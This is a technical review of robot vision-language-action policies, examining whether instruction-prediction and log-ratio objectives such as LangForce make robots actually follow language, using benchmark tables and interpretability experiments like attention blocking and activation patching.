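| One block, new colour | 2/30 | 7/30 | 9/30 |
| Two blocks, new colour | 0/30 | 1/30 | 3/30 |
| One of four vegetables | 71/120 | – | 97/120 |

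For the blocks, the group recorded 100 demonstrations each with green, blue and yellow, always with several colours on the table, and kept red for the test. The vegetable test gives the strongest evidence, because the same scene is used with four instructions and the 22-point difference is far larger than chance would explain. But the baseline's 59% is well above the 25% expected from random choice, so it was using the instruction too. The paper reports only completed tasks, not how often the arm reached for the wrong vegetable, so some of the improvement may come from better grasping. It also has no ablations on the physical arm, so it is unknown whether the log-ratio term contributed.

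### The loss doesn't contain the action

The derivation in the paper's appendix correctly shows that the two forms of the log ratio are equal. Both forms contain the action $a$, but LangForce's training loss contains $H_{\text{image}}$ instead.

In the image-only branch the queries come before the instruction, so $H_{\text{image}}$ depends only on the image and the model's weights. Anyone who has the image could compute it. It therefore can't carry any information about the instruction that the image lacks:

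$$I(\ell;H_{\text{image}}\mid s)=0$$

Lian and colleagues justify the substitution by saying that the queries encode the action through the image-only policy, but at best the queries encode a guess at the action made without reading the instruction. At the balanced table, before the arm moves, the queries have the same values whether the instruction names the mug or the bowl. The best possible prediction therefore gives each instruction a probability of one half. This is equally true for a policy that obeys, one that always takes the mug, and one that always takes the object not named, so $R$ doesn't distinguish between them.

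$R$ can still be positive, because a neural network's predictions are imperfect. Write $q_1$ for the model's prediction after the image and the queries, $q_0$ for its prediction after the image alone, and $p$ for the true distribution of instructions given the scene. On average,

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_0)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_1)\big]$$

This is the difference between two prediction errors. It is positive when the model predicts instructions better with the queries in between than without them. A positive value is unsurprising, since training covers only the prediction with the queries.

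The stop-gradient also removes the second half of the ratio from training:

$$\nabla_\theta R=\nabla_\theta\log q(\ell\mid s,H_{\text{image}})$$

That is the gradient of ordinary instruction prediction from the scene, except that the prediction can also use the 64 queries. Lian and colleagues warn that predicting instructions from the scene can strengthen the visual shortcut. *LangForce.py*, Yu and Ye's implementation for the starVLA training library, also detaches the baseline prediction before computing the ratio, and its language term doesn't include actions.

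The obvious fixes also have problems. If the decoder read $H_{\text{full}}$, it could copy the instruction, since those queries come after the words. If the loss instead used the first form of the ratio, $\log\pi(a^*\mid s,\ell)-\log p(a^*\mid s)$, with the recorded action $a^*$ and the second term held constant, its gradient would be exactly that of behaviour cloning. To match the formula and add an incentive that cloning lacks, the loss would have to score movements that the policy itself generates under the instruction.

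The image-only action loss is also less of a safeguard than the Bayesian account suggests. Lian and colleagues propose that the image-only branch absorbs the dataset's biases so that the full branch can focus on language. But both branches share an action head that learns to reproduce the same recorded action in each, and nothing subtracts one prediction from the other or requires them to differ.

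### What the log-ratio term may do instead

A gain of about five points is still unexplained. My best guess is that the term improves the queries, but I base this on the structure of the loss, not on any experiment.

The model uses the queries to predict the words of the instruction, so the gradient trains the queries to encode whatever in the image helps predict those words, such as which objects are present and which one the arm is approaching. The full branch uses the same query vectors and weights, so its action head may also receive better features. Word prediction may have helped Hermann and colleagues' agent in much the same way.

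The term may also protect the model's language ability. After ordinary robot training, QwenGR00T answered a math question with repetitive gibberish, while LangForce solved it. Lian and colleagues credit their objective, which they say forces actions to depend on language. The objective doesn't do that, so regular practice at predicting text is a simpler explanation, though not a complete one. The version of QwenGR00T that predicted instructions directly from the image stayed fluent but tended to reply with robot commands, and described a VLA as "a blue cloth". These are a handful of example conversations, so they show only that the two kinds of training had different effects.

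Lian and colleagues' main evidence that plain instruction prediction isn't enough is that version's score of 56.9%. But it differs from LangForce in three ways, including the lack of both the queries and the image-only branch. A fairer control would keep the complete architecture but predict the instruction directly from the image instead of through the queries. If this control also reached about 66%, the position of the queries wouldn't matter, but if it stayed near 61%, the benefit would have to come from training the queries.

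The term does the opposite of Gerigk and colleagues' method, which trains visual features to carry less information about the task. They found that visual cues push a VLA's internal action representation towards the shortcut in its early layers, and that models differ in whether later layers realign it with the instruction. Making the task easier to infer from the image could strengthen this early effect, but it might do little harm in a model whose later layers correct it.

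### Uncertainty or bad prediction?

Lian and colleagues support their theory with one direct measurement. On 40,000 samples from LIBERO Goal, they computed how badly each model predicts the true instruction from the image. The loss was 8.51 nats per token for QwenGR00T, the baseline, and 9.47 for LangForce (a nat is about 1.44 bits, and a token is a word or part of one). They interpret LangForce's higher loss as a sign that it preserves the natural uncertainty about the task, while QwenGR00T has become overconfident.

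These losses are much too large to reflect only true uncertainty about the instruction. With ten equally likely tasks, that uncertainty is only about 2.3 nats for the whole instruction, or 0.29 nats per token if the instruction has eight tokens. The baseline's loss over the same eight tokens would be about 68 nats. A prediction loss is the sum of the true uncertainty and the model's error, so at least 65 of those nats are error.

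LangForce's loss of 9.47 nats per token equals that of a model choosing uniformly among about 13,000 tokens. Choosing uniformly from Qwen's entire vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens would give 11.9 nats. The increase from one model to the other is nearly 8 nats in total over eight tokens, more than three times the total uncertainty there is to preserve, so LangForce is worse at this prediction.

The stop-gradient on $\log q(\ell\mid s)$ was supposed to prevent this kind of deterioration, but it blocks only the gradient through that term. The two branches share their weights, so training one prediction can still damage the other. LangForce may also have learned to produce instructions after the queries, in which case it would do badly in a test that omits the queries.

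The released code makes the size of this loss matter in another way. It includes two features that the paper's formula doesn't mention. One restricts the log ratio to the 16 tokens that are hardest to predict from the image. The other, which Yu and Ye call a "shortcut gate", multiplies the ratio by

$$g=\sigma\!\left(\frac{0.7\,m-n}{0.5}\right)$$

where $n$ is the example's average loss per token when predicting the instruction from the image, $m$ is a running average of $n$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weight is therefore smaller when the image says little about the instruction. Those are the examples in which a policy most needs to read it, so the gate seems to work against the stated aim.

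If $n$ and $m$ were both 0.3, which is about right for ten tasks, $g$ would be 0.46. If both were 9.47, $g$ would be 0.003, and the log-ratio term would almost vanish. The losses during training may have been much lower than those measured on LIBERO Goal, so this doesn't show that the term was inactive. But Lian and colleagues publish a SimplerEnv training script that specifies the same version of the code, in which the gate is on by default. Logging $g$ during training would show whether the term was active.

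Xu and colleagues estimated the same kind of uncertainty more sensibly, by training a classifier to choose among a dataset's instructions from a single frame. On LIBERO Object, the entropy of its predictions was $1.6\times10^{-9}$, effectively zero, as expected when each scene has one task. On their own dataset, with 75 instructions, it was 0.072. This is surprisingly low, because each scene contains four objects and the target is chosen at random, which should leave about 1.4 nats before the arm moves. Later frames may explain the difference, since they show which object the arm has picked up. The classifier could also be overconfident, or have memorised which target went with each of the 500 training set-ups.

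### What other groups found

Park and colleagues tested the public LangForce model in SimplerEnv with four times the usual number of steps. It succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for QwenGR00T, over three runs of 96 episodes each. This independently supports a gain of around eight points for the released model. The advantage disappeared when they trained both models themselves on the original instructions using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, with LangForce scoring 53.5% and QwenGR00T 57.3%. The limited training may have put LangForce at a disadvantage, but its benefit evidently depends on how the models are trained.

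They also tested whether the robot followed corrections, a harder form of instruction following. After a failed attempt, another model used the video to write a correction, such as a different direction in which to move the gripper. The robot then tried again from the same starting position, with the correction added to its instruction. In control runs, it received either a correction with the content reversed or no correction and a new random seed.

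| Second attempt | QwenGR00T | LangForce |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, new random seed | 22.5% | 9.5% |
| Correction | 8.5% | 6.0% |
| Reversed correction | 7.0% | 1.2% |

LangForce did somewhat better with the true correction than with the reversed one, but with only 84 failed episodes the difference could easily be due to chance ($p=0.22$). Neither model benefited from being told what had gone wrong. LangForce's failed episodes may also be harder than the other model's, because it fails less often.

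Park and colleagues compared how much attention models gave to the correction and to the original instruction at the point where language reaches the action. Of the five models tested, LangForce gave the correction the most attention relative to the original instruction, slightly more than it gave the instruction itself. So a model can attend to words without acting on what they mean. Extra text did affect LangForce's behaviour, but not usefully. When a second model gave it a new sub-step instruction at regular intervals, success fell from 73.6% to 56.9%, a larger drop than QwenGR00T's.

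Changing the training data altered how actions depend on words much more clearly than LangForce's objective has. The group kept the recorded movements but added a sentence to each segment describing how the arm moves there. Across five model families, including LangForce, models trained on the new data moved the arm in the direction given by a correction in about 84% of episodes, compared with 53% for models trained on the original instructions. Chance is 50%. The new data didn't consistently raise task success, and the improvement didn't extend to unfamiliar requests, such as grasping a carrot by its green end.

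The most favourable outside evidence for LangForce comes from *APT*, which tested it on LIBERO-PRO. When the instruction named a different object in a familiar scene, LangForce succeeded 48% of the time on the Spatial suite, compared with 1% for $\pi_{0.5}$. Averaged over all four suites, the rates were 21% and about 1%. When the instruction stayed the same but the objects had swapped places, LangForce did worse than $\pi_{0.5}$, succeeding 7% of the time compared with 21%.

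*APT* suggests that strengthening the link between action and language made LangForce neglect the visual cues it needs to adapt to a new layout. The comparison can't establish this trade-off because the two models have different backbones, pretraining and action heads, and QwenGR00T wasn't tested. LangForce's strength with new targets and its weakness with new layouts might both come from the architecture it was built on.

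A policy can score well on a mutual-information objective without doing what it is told. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found that altered instructions on LIBERO Goal made policies carry out other tasks from their training data, often ones that didn't satisfy the request. A readout that took account of the scene predicted which training task the robot would perform in 34 of 45 cases, compared with 22 for a method based on surface wording. The words clearly influenced the actions, so even a correctly implemented mutual-information objective would reward this behavior, just as it would reward always taking the object that wasn't named.

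### Learning to act before reading the instruction

Xu and colleagues' BayesVLA starts from the same factorisation but changes the order of training instead of adding an information term. It divides a task into two phases.

Before contact, an existing model, AnyGrasp, proposes feasible grasps for all the objects in the scene. A second network compares each grasp with the instruction and picks one. After contact, a diffusion model produces the rest of the movement. Xu and colleagues first train this model on half of the data, using only images and actions. They then freeze it, insert new layers that take the instruction as input, and train only those layers and the output layer on the other half. Because the frozen layers can already generate movements, the new ones can lower the loss mainly by using the instruction.

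They tested it in simulated scenes with four objects each, where the instruction is needed to know which one to pick up:

| Test scenes | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_{0.5}$ | BayesVLA | BayesVLA, one-stage training after contact | BayesVLA, steered by an instruction classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 26% | 48% | 84% | 84% | 0% |
| New objects | 10% | 38% | 56% | 52% | 0% |
| New containers | 10% | 40% | 60% | 48% | 0% |
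| New objects and surroundings | 10% | 32% | 46% | 46% | 0% |

Much of BayesVLA's lead comes from grasping. Xu and colleagues report that $\pi_{0.5}$ usually understood the instruction in scenes with familiar objects but misaligned its gripper, a problem that AnyGrasp largely solves. Without the separate grasping phase, BayesVLA did slightly worse than $\pi_{0.5}$. When the two-stage training was also removed, it fell to slightly below $\pi_0$ and no longer followed instructions reliably. So the two-stage training seems to help, but it accounts for only part of the difference in the table.

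The last column shows the most literal use of Bayes' rule in these experiments. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a movement matched an instruction, then used its gradient to steer the image-only policy. The classifier did well on its training data, but it couldn't tell the objects apart in even slightly different scenes, and its gradient drove the arm off course. On opening ovens and drawers, where there was less to confuse, the same design succeeded 47% and 45% of the time, compared with 92% and 86% for the standard version. Using a decoder to score the policy's own actions gives the right incentive in principle, but all of the decoder's mistakes carry over to the policy.

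The standard BayesVLA avoids this by never estimating the probability of the instruction. Its grasp selector learns which grasp is right given the instruction, and its later layers learn by imitation. These parts are called the "likelihood" because of their role in the formula, but they don't compute one.

There is also a way to use the log ratio without any extra training loss. A system with both a full and an image-only policy can exaggerate the difference between them when it acts:

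$$\pi_w(a\mid s,\ell)\;\propto\;p(a\mid s)\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s,\ell)}{p(a\mid s)}\right]^{w}$$

With $w=1$ this is the ordinary policy, and a larger $w$ favours actions that the instruction makes more likely. Fang and colleagues describe the visual shortcut in the same Bayesian terms, as an image-only preference that the instruction is too weak to override. *APT* classes their remedy among methods that steer a policy while it acts. LangForce trains both policies but discards the image-only one after training, so it never uses the ratio for steering. Steering can only amplify an existing difference between the two policies. If they choose the same action, the ratio is 1 and $w$ has no effect.

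*APT* is the successor to BayesVLA. It drops the separate grasping phase and trains the action expert without language on large robot datasets. It then adds the instruction and trains all of the action expert's layers together instead of freezing the earlier ones. On the same kind of four-object scenes, it provides a cleaner test of the training order:

| Training | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
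|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| Two stages | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

The one-stage and two-stage versions both train the vision-language model along with the action expert, using an ordinary imitation loss throughout. The two-stage version's gains of 24 to 28 points in the three unfamiliar settings are more than twice LangForce's largest average gain on a simulated benchmark, 11.3 points. The first stage adds 100,000 training steps, so unless the one-stage version received equivalent training, some of the gain may come from extra practice at movement.

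On LIBERO-PRO, the two-stage model averaged a 27% success rate, compared with 14% for LangForce and 11% for $\pi_{0.5}$. It beat LangForce both when the target changed (28% against 21%) and when the objects swapped places (27% against 7%). On a physical arm, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 61 of 80 trials, compared with 36 for $\pi_{0.5}$. When one prompt contained two tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ tended to keep doing the first, putting every object into the storage box, while *APT*'s policy usually went on to the second.

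## Do these objectives leave a goal inside the policy that steers its actions?

Apart from the work on skill codes, we found no experiment that took a policy trained to predict its instruction, changed the state that encodes the instruction, and observed what the robot did. Most of the direct evidence comes from ordinary VLAs, which several groups studied in 2026. They found that the requested object is easy to read from a VLA's hidden states even when the arm goes to a different one. This counts against losses that only reward making the instruction readable from hidden states, although "encoded" can mean several different things.

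### What each test can show

The simplest test is to change the instruction and keep the scene the same. If the arm takes the mug when told to take the bowl, the instruction isn't determining the target. Taking the bowl shows that the instruction does determine the target, at least in that scene, but neither result identifies a goal inside the policy.

How much a probe reveals depends on which of the policy's hidden states it reads. Most VLAs are transformers, which keep a separate hidden state for each token, such as a word, a patch of the image or an action being generated. A probe can easily recover the target from the word tokens, because the target's name was part of the input there. Recovering it from the action tokens is more informative, because the information had to reach them from other tokens. Neither result shows that the policy uses the information.

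Tokens exchange information through attention, and an experimenter can block chosen connections during a run. If the robot then fails, it needed those connections under the test conditions. But the network never trained with connections missing, so the disruption itself can also cause failures. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls blocking connections a test of necessity and leaves sufficiency to other methods.

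Activation patching comes closest to testing for a goal variable. The experimenter records a hidden state while the policy follows one instruction, then copies it into a run with a different instruction. If the arm switches targets, the copied state was enough to redirect it. However, a large hidden state also contains information besides the goal, such as the image from the first run, and that information could have caused the switch.

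### Asking for a different object in the same scene

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (*Encoded but Not in Control*, 2026) ran the instruction test on LIBERO Object. Each of its ten scenes contains several objects the robot could pick up, and the group requested each object other than the original target in turn. They tested two VLAs, $\pi_{0.5}$ and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two models that also learn to predict future video. Depending on the model, the arm went for the original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested object in 0.5% to 13.0%. On physical robots, $\pi_{0.5}$ went for the requested object 10.8% of the time and GR00T 4.2%.

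The words still had some effect, since replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s success at the original Object tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. But a drop in performance under a garbled instruction shows only that the policy is sensitive to language, not that it uses language to choose its target.

Fang and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 tasks of this kind. Some request objects that were only part of the background in training or were absent from the fine-tuning data. $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the scene's old training task in 60.9%. The group then removed the old target from one set of scenes. Averaged over three models, the gripper touched the requested object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%, and success rose from 20% to 40%. Removing a wrong object would help any policy somewhat, but the size of the change suggests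 that these models had some ability to follow the new instruction, which the familiar object was overriding.

Zhang and colleagues distinguished two kinds of failure by requesting a different object in five familiar scenes and recording where the gripper first closed. The requested object was no longer where it had been in the demonstrations for that object, so a policy that had memorised that location would miss it.

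| Model | At the scene's usual target | Where the requested object stood in training | On the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100/100 | 0/100 | 0/100 |
| TurboVLA | 100/100 | 0/100 | 0/100 |
| SmolVLA | 167/200 | 30/200 | 0/200 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 3/200 | 191/200 | 0/200 |
| $\pi_0$ | 0/200 | 197/200 | 0/200 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 36/200 | 157/200 | 2/200 |

The first three models mostly ignored the new words. The other three mostly used them, but to select a remembered place. SmolVLA completely resisted the camera-angle shortcut in the experiments of Gerigk and colleagues, so its result here is surprising, and evidently resistance to one visual cue doesn't carry over to others.

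The two groups disagree about $\pi_{0.5}$. Jiang and colleagues found that it usually went for the scene's original target, while Zhang and colleagues found that it usually went to where the requested object used to be. The layout of LIBERO Object may explain part of this difference. In the demonstrations, the target always stands in one of two places, so an arm heading for the requested object's old position will sometimes reach the original target. But the layout can't explain all of the difference, because Jiang and colleagues' two categories cover 99.5% of $\pi_{0.5}$'s trials, leaving almost none in which the arm went to a third object. The groups may have tested differently trained versions of the model.

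A training objective that makes actions depend more on the words of the instruction could help a policy that always returns to the scene's usual target. A policy that goes to a remembered place for each object would already nearly satisfy that objective, because its actions already depend on the words.

### What exactly is encoded?

Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T to predict the requested object. Accuracy was close to 100% both before and after the models were fine-tuned on robot tasks. The probes couldn't have relied on the scene alone, because each scene appeared with requests for six different objects.

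This is weaker evidence than it looks. Every instruction had the form "pick up the [object] and place it in the basket", and the probe read the average state of the instruction's own tokens. A network that only passed its input along would do just as well. The result shows that fine-tuning didn't erase the target's name, but not that the network had connected the name to anything in the picture.

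The same states also changed in a way that is consistent with the failure. Before fine-tuning, they clustered by requested object, but afterwards those in $\pi_{0.5}$'s middle layers clustered mainly by scene. The group also split the states into 12 components, and all 12 shifted towards the scene and away from the target in every layer analysed from the second onward. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that this shift caused the arm to go to the wrong object.

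Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model connects an object's name to the object's current position. They moved objects and measured the attention from the name's tokens to the image patches showing the moved object. In $\pi_{0.5}$, this attention was 6.4 times the image average when the instruction named the moved object and 1.3 times when it named something else. In $\pi_0$, it was 0.8 times the average in both cases. This difference between the models existed before either was trained on LIBERO.

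They also replaced the object's name and measured which image tokens changed. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the tokens covering the two named objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the rest of the image. In $\pi_0$, they changed about half as much as the rest. So both models represent the word, but only $\pi_{0.5}$ reliably links it to a place in the current picture. $\pi_{0.5}$ can reasonably be said to encode its target without acting on it, while $\pi_0$'s problem seems to start earlier.

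Gerigk and colleagues measured the states from which the action is computed in their swapped-camera test. For a swapped case $x$, let $h(x)$ be the average final-layer state of the action tokens. Let $c_{\text{task}}$ be the typical state in training for the requested task, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ the typical state for the task that the camera angle suggests. The "action margin" is

$$m(x)=\frac{\lVert h(x)-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h(x)-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

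The margin lies between −1, when the state matches the requested task, and 1, when it matches the task the camera suggests. Computing it takes only the first frame of each recording, so the robot doesn't have to move. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with shortcut behaviour. The 21 cases aren't independent, because each of the seven models was tested at three camera differences. But the margin predicts what the robot will do, which the near-perfect probes on the word tokens could not.

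### Blocking the paths from words to movement

Shi and colleagues blocked attention throughout $\pi_{0.5}$ and measured its success on the four LIBERO suites, with 200 trials each:

| Connections blocked | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Between image and text | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| From text to action | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
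| Both of the above | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
| From image to action | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Goal column is the most useful because its ten tasks share a scene. In that column, blocking the direct path from text to action made no difference. Blocking the exchange between image and text reduced success to roughly chance, even though the action tokens could still attend to the text directly. On this suite, the instruction determines which task the policy performs by changing the image features.

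With both paths blocked, the instruction can't reach the action. The scores in that row are close to the 71.6%, 10.2%, 68.2% and 56.6% that Fang and colleagues got by giving $\pi_{0.5}$ no instruction. That is a good sign that the blocking works.

The Long column shows how such tests can mislead. Blocking one path reduced success to zero, but also blocking a second path restored it to 71.5%, so the policy didn't fail for lack of information about the task. Words seem to disrupt the action when they reach it without first being combined with the image. Similarly, the drop to 39% came from blocking all the text tokens. Blocking only the words of the instruction lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s success by just 1.3 points, so most of the drop probably came from blocking other tokens, such as the line break at the end of the prompt.

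OpenVLA, an older model, by contrast failed every trial when its action tokens had no access to the text, so a result for one VLA may not hold for another.

All of these tests used familiar scenes, which hide the conflict between the direct path and the image path because both send the arm to the same spot. When Zhang and colleagues moved the requested object, the direct path in $\pi_{0.5}$ often overrode the image path, and blocking the direct path raised task success from 15 to 81 of 200 trials. With that path blocked in the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials.

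They then used the two effects to steer the model without retraining it. $\pi_{0.5}$ turns random noise into a movement over several small steps. At each step they replaced the predicted change $v$ with

$$\tilde v = v + 5\,v_{\text{image}} - v_{\text{direct}}$$

where $v_{\text{image}}$ and $v_{\text{direct}}$ are the parts of $v$ that disappear when the corresponding path is blocked. On LIBERO Object scenes with swapped objects, this raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the ordinary LIBERO suites fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The model evidently contained usable information about where the target was and often failed to act on it. Barbecue sauce was an exception. The model's attention showed little preference for it when the instruction named it, and the steering didn't help.

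Fang and colleagues' own method amplifies the effect of the whole instruction. On LIBERO-CF, it raised the share of trials in which $\pi_{0.5}$ touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%, or to 46.3% with a separately trained image-only policy. When Zhang and colleagues tested the simpler version on swapped objects, the average reaching rate fell slightly, from 62.6% to 61.1%. For the alphabet soup, the number of successful reaches fell from 21 to 5 out of 50, and in most trials the arm went to the butter that now stood in the soup's old place. Amplifying the instruction's effect can therefore reduce accuracy if the words lead the policy to recall a location. Objectives that reward mutual information between words and actions carry the same risk.

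### Copying one run's state into another

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* replaced the whole image-and-text state read by $\pi_{0.5}$'s action layers with one from a different LIBERO Object task, whose target was also in the current scene. The arm ended up nearer that other target in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of the 200 control runs. With GR00T, it did so in 121 of 200 runs. The state clearly influences where the arm goes. But neither model ever completed the other task, and the copied state included the other scene's image, so the experiment doesn't isolate a goal.

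A second experiment kept the picture the same and, for a single prediction, changed only the instruction used to compute the state. The change in movement was closer in direction to the new task's demonstrations than to those of other tasks (average cosine similarity of 0.44 versus 0.18). This is cleaner evidence that the instruction-dependent part of the state affects the movement, although it covers only one moment.

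Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, designed a comparison that separates the identity of the requested object from its location. They studied $\pi_{0.5}$ and two other VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. Suppose the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. The experimenter copies a state from one of three other runs:

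| Run that supplies the state | If the state holds the object's identity | If the state holds the target's location |
|---|---|---|
| Fruits exchanged, "pick up the banana" | Arm goes right | Arm goes left |
| Fruits in place, "pick up the banana" | Arm goes right | Arm goes right |
| Fruits exchanged, "pick up the apple" | Arm goes left | Arm goes right |

They scored each copy by how far it moved the predicted path towards the path for the other fruit. Let $d$ be the shift that the copy caused, and $D$ the full shift from the original path to the path for the other fruit. The score is

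$$E=\frac{d\cdot D}{D\cdot D}$$

A score of 0 means no movement in that direction, and 1 means that the path moved all the way.

States at the noun in early layers followed the pattern for identity. This is not very surprising, because copying the state of the word "banana" near the input is almost the same as editing the instruction. States at the text tokens in later layers followed the pattern for location, even when the two runs had identical instructions. In $\pi_{0.5}$, states at the image tokens did too. The action layers read this location mainly through a band of one to three layers. In MolmoBot, replacing what they read at a single layer moved the path more than halfway. In the first comparison, where the target's location stayed the same, no such replacement had an effect above 0.022 in any of the three models.

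Ordinary VLAs, trained without any loss for predicting their instruction, already contain a state that passes much of the third test. This state first represents a word and later a location, and changing it redirects the arm. An instruction-prediction loss would have to produce a more reliable state than this before we could say that it created a goal variable.

The experiment covers only 13 pairs of objects and the first moment of each run, and it measures predicted movement instead of completed tasks. *When Does Language Matter?* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that language influences VLAs mostly at certain steps of a run, so a goal might matter later in ways that a first-step test would miss. Swann and colleagues have some evidence from complete runs, in which a version of MolmoBot whose action layers read only three of the 36 layers succeeded on 46.7% of 3,000 trials, compared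 with 46.9% for the original. When they adapted the original to read only one layer, it reached 44.5% with a layer from the important band and 17.8% with one from outside it.

### What can a loss on the encoding add?

A decoder attached to the word tokens can add almost nothing to the policy's training. Jiang and colleagues' probes identified the target from these tokens almost perfectly before the models had trained on any robot tasks, and still did so when the arm went to the wrong object. The decoder's loss would therefore start low and stay low whether or not the policy followed its instructions. Similarly, in navigation with AuxRN, a decoder that recovered many more words did not improve navigation.

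Attaching the decoder to the action tokens looks more promising, because in shortcut-prone models these tokens fail to represent the requested task, though only when the camera angles are swapped. The training data contains no such cases, so the decoder can predict the task from traces of the camera angle, and its loss will be low even for a policy that relies entirely on the shortcut. Adding recordings with the angles swapped would fix this, but the ordinary action loss would then also penalise the shortcut, so it isn't clear how much the decoder would still contribute.

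A model like $\pi_0$ has a different problem. It encodes the word but doesn't link it to the moved object, and recovering the sentence doesn't require that link. Training the image features at the bowl's position to predict the word "bowl" might help create the link, which would be a reason to train the encoding. But $\pi_{0.5}$ shows that a policy can have the link and still often fail to act on it.

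Training on actions that depend on both the words and the scene addresses the failure more directly. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* paired each original demonstration with a new one in which the objects are in different places, so the same instruction requires a different movement, and trained on the two together. This raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s average success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. On a physical arm, with 400 demonstrations for each method, success at new positions rose from 3 to 35 of 40 trials. Neither result involved predicting the instruction.

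### Acting through an explicit goal

Darabi and Trivedi (2026), in *ProGAL-VLA*, tried to build the missing connection into the architecture. Their system works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model turns the instruction into a short sub-goal, such as "grasp green mug".
2. An object detector and a tracking module list the objects in the scene, with their appearance and position in three dimensions.
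3. An attention layer compares the sub-goal with each object and produces a weighted average of the objects' features, the goal embedding $g_t$.
4. The controller receives $g_t$, the camera image and the robot's joint readings, but not the instruction.

The controller learns by imitation. A second loss trains the sub-goal to match the right object better than the others in the scene. The system labels the object closest to the gripper at the end of that part of the demonstration as the right one. This resembles instruction prediction, except that the words have to match an object instead of being recovered by a decoder.

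Darabi and Trivedi call the embedding "verified". The attention layer always returns an average of the objects, even if none matches, so the check measures how widely the attention is spread. If the spread is too wide, the robot asks for clarification.

Their theory shows how far the design can guarantee obedience. With $\ell$ for the instruction, $a$ for the action, and $s$ for the image and joint readings together, their result is

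$$I(\ell;a\mid s)=I(\ell;g_t\mid s)-I(\ell;g_t\mid a,s)$$

The first term on the right is how much the embedding reveals about the instruction, and the matching loss tends to increase it. The second is how much the embedding still reveals about the instruction once the action is known. If the controller ignores the embedding, the two terms are equal and the action carries no information about the instruction. The controller can ignore it because it also receives the image and can guess the task from that. One of the paper's formal assumptions is that the action depends on the image only through $g_t$. This isn't true of the system as described, but the proof needs only the weaker assumption that the instruction affects the action only through $g_t$.

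On LIBERO-Plus, ProGAL-VLA succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the best competing system in the table, a version of OpenVLA-OFT. The paper highlights a gain from 30.3% to 71.5% when the benchmark changes the robot's configuration, but another model, UniVLA, already reached 46.2% there, and this kind of change doesn't test whether the robot follows its instructions. With reworded instructions, success was 93.6% compared with 85.8%. ProGAL-VLA did worse than the OpenVLA-OFT version under changed lighting and image noise.

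The results on Darabi and Trivedi's own benchmark say more about instructions, because its scenes contain several similar objects, such as two red blocks and a blue one:

| System | Right object, clear instruction | Asks for clarification, ambiguous instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74% | 9% |
| ProGAL-VLA without the matching loss | 82% | 42% |
| ProGAL-VLA | 89% | 81% |

The matching loss added seven points when the instruction was clear, on top of eight from the rest of the system. This is some of the better evidence that training a link between words and objects helps a robot choose correctly. Darabi and Trivedi also report an index of how little the action depends on the instruction. On simple instructions, it fell from 0.36 for OpenVLA to 0.08. The index is based on mutual information, so a robot that reliably took the wrong object for each instruction would also score well.

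None of the experiments in the main paper replaces the embedding $g_t$ during a run. Doing so would be a natural test, because $g_t$ has a fixed place in the system and consists of object features. An experimenter could keep the instruction at "pick up the green mug", insert the embedding for the red mug, and see which one the arm takes. If it still took the green mug, the controller would be getting its target from somewhere other than $g_t$.

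### The methods against the four tests

The table applies the four tests to the main methods, with ordinary VLAs for comparison. "None found" means that no such test was found, though one may exist. A higher success rate in new scenes doesn't count towards the fourth test, because it measures the whole robot's performance, not the state in question. LISA and CoBoVLA pass the third test most clearly, but LISA has no instruction decoder and CoBoVLA was not compared with a version lacking one, so the goal variable may not have come from predicting the instruction.

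| Method | 1. Instruction readable | 2. More than the scene reveals | 3. Changing it changes the task | 4. New scenes and wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VLAs | Yes, at the word tokens | Yes | Partly: the arm changes direction, but no copied task was completed | Often fails when objects move |
| Predicting the steps of a plan (Hejna and colleagues) | The steps are, but the agent's own instruction wasn't the main target | None found | None found | None found |
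| Predicting the direction of motion (Anchor-Align) | Only the direction, 94% | None found | None found | No: 30% on a new suite |
| Reward for describable routes (RCM) | The critic reads the route, not a state | None found | None found | None found |
| Route retelling (AuxRN) | Partly: 26% of words | None found | None found | The 26% is for new buildings; no test of new wordings found |
| Skill codes without a decoder (LISA) | Yes, for one code | Yes, for one code | Yes, for one code | Several starting positions; one of four wordings failed |
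| Skill codes with a decoder (LCSD) | Trained for | None found | None found | None found |
| Codes for paraphrases (CoBoVLA) | Yes | Yes | Yes: 175 of 181 wrong codes led to the other task's plan | Most new wordings; often fails in new scenes |
| Log-ratio loss (LangForce) | None found for the state that drives the action | None found | None found | None found |
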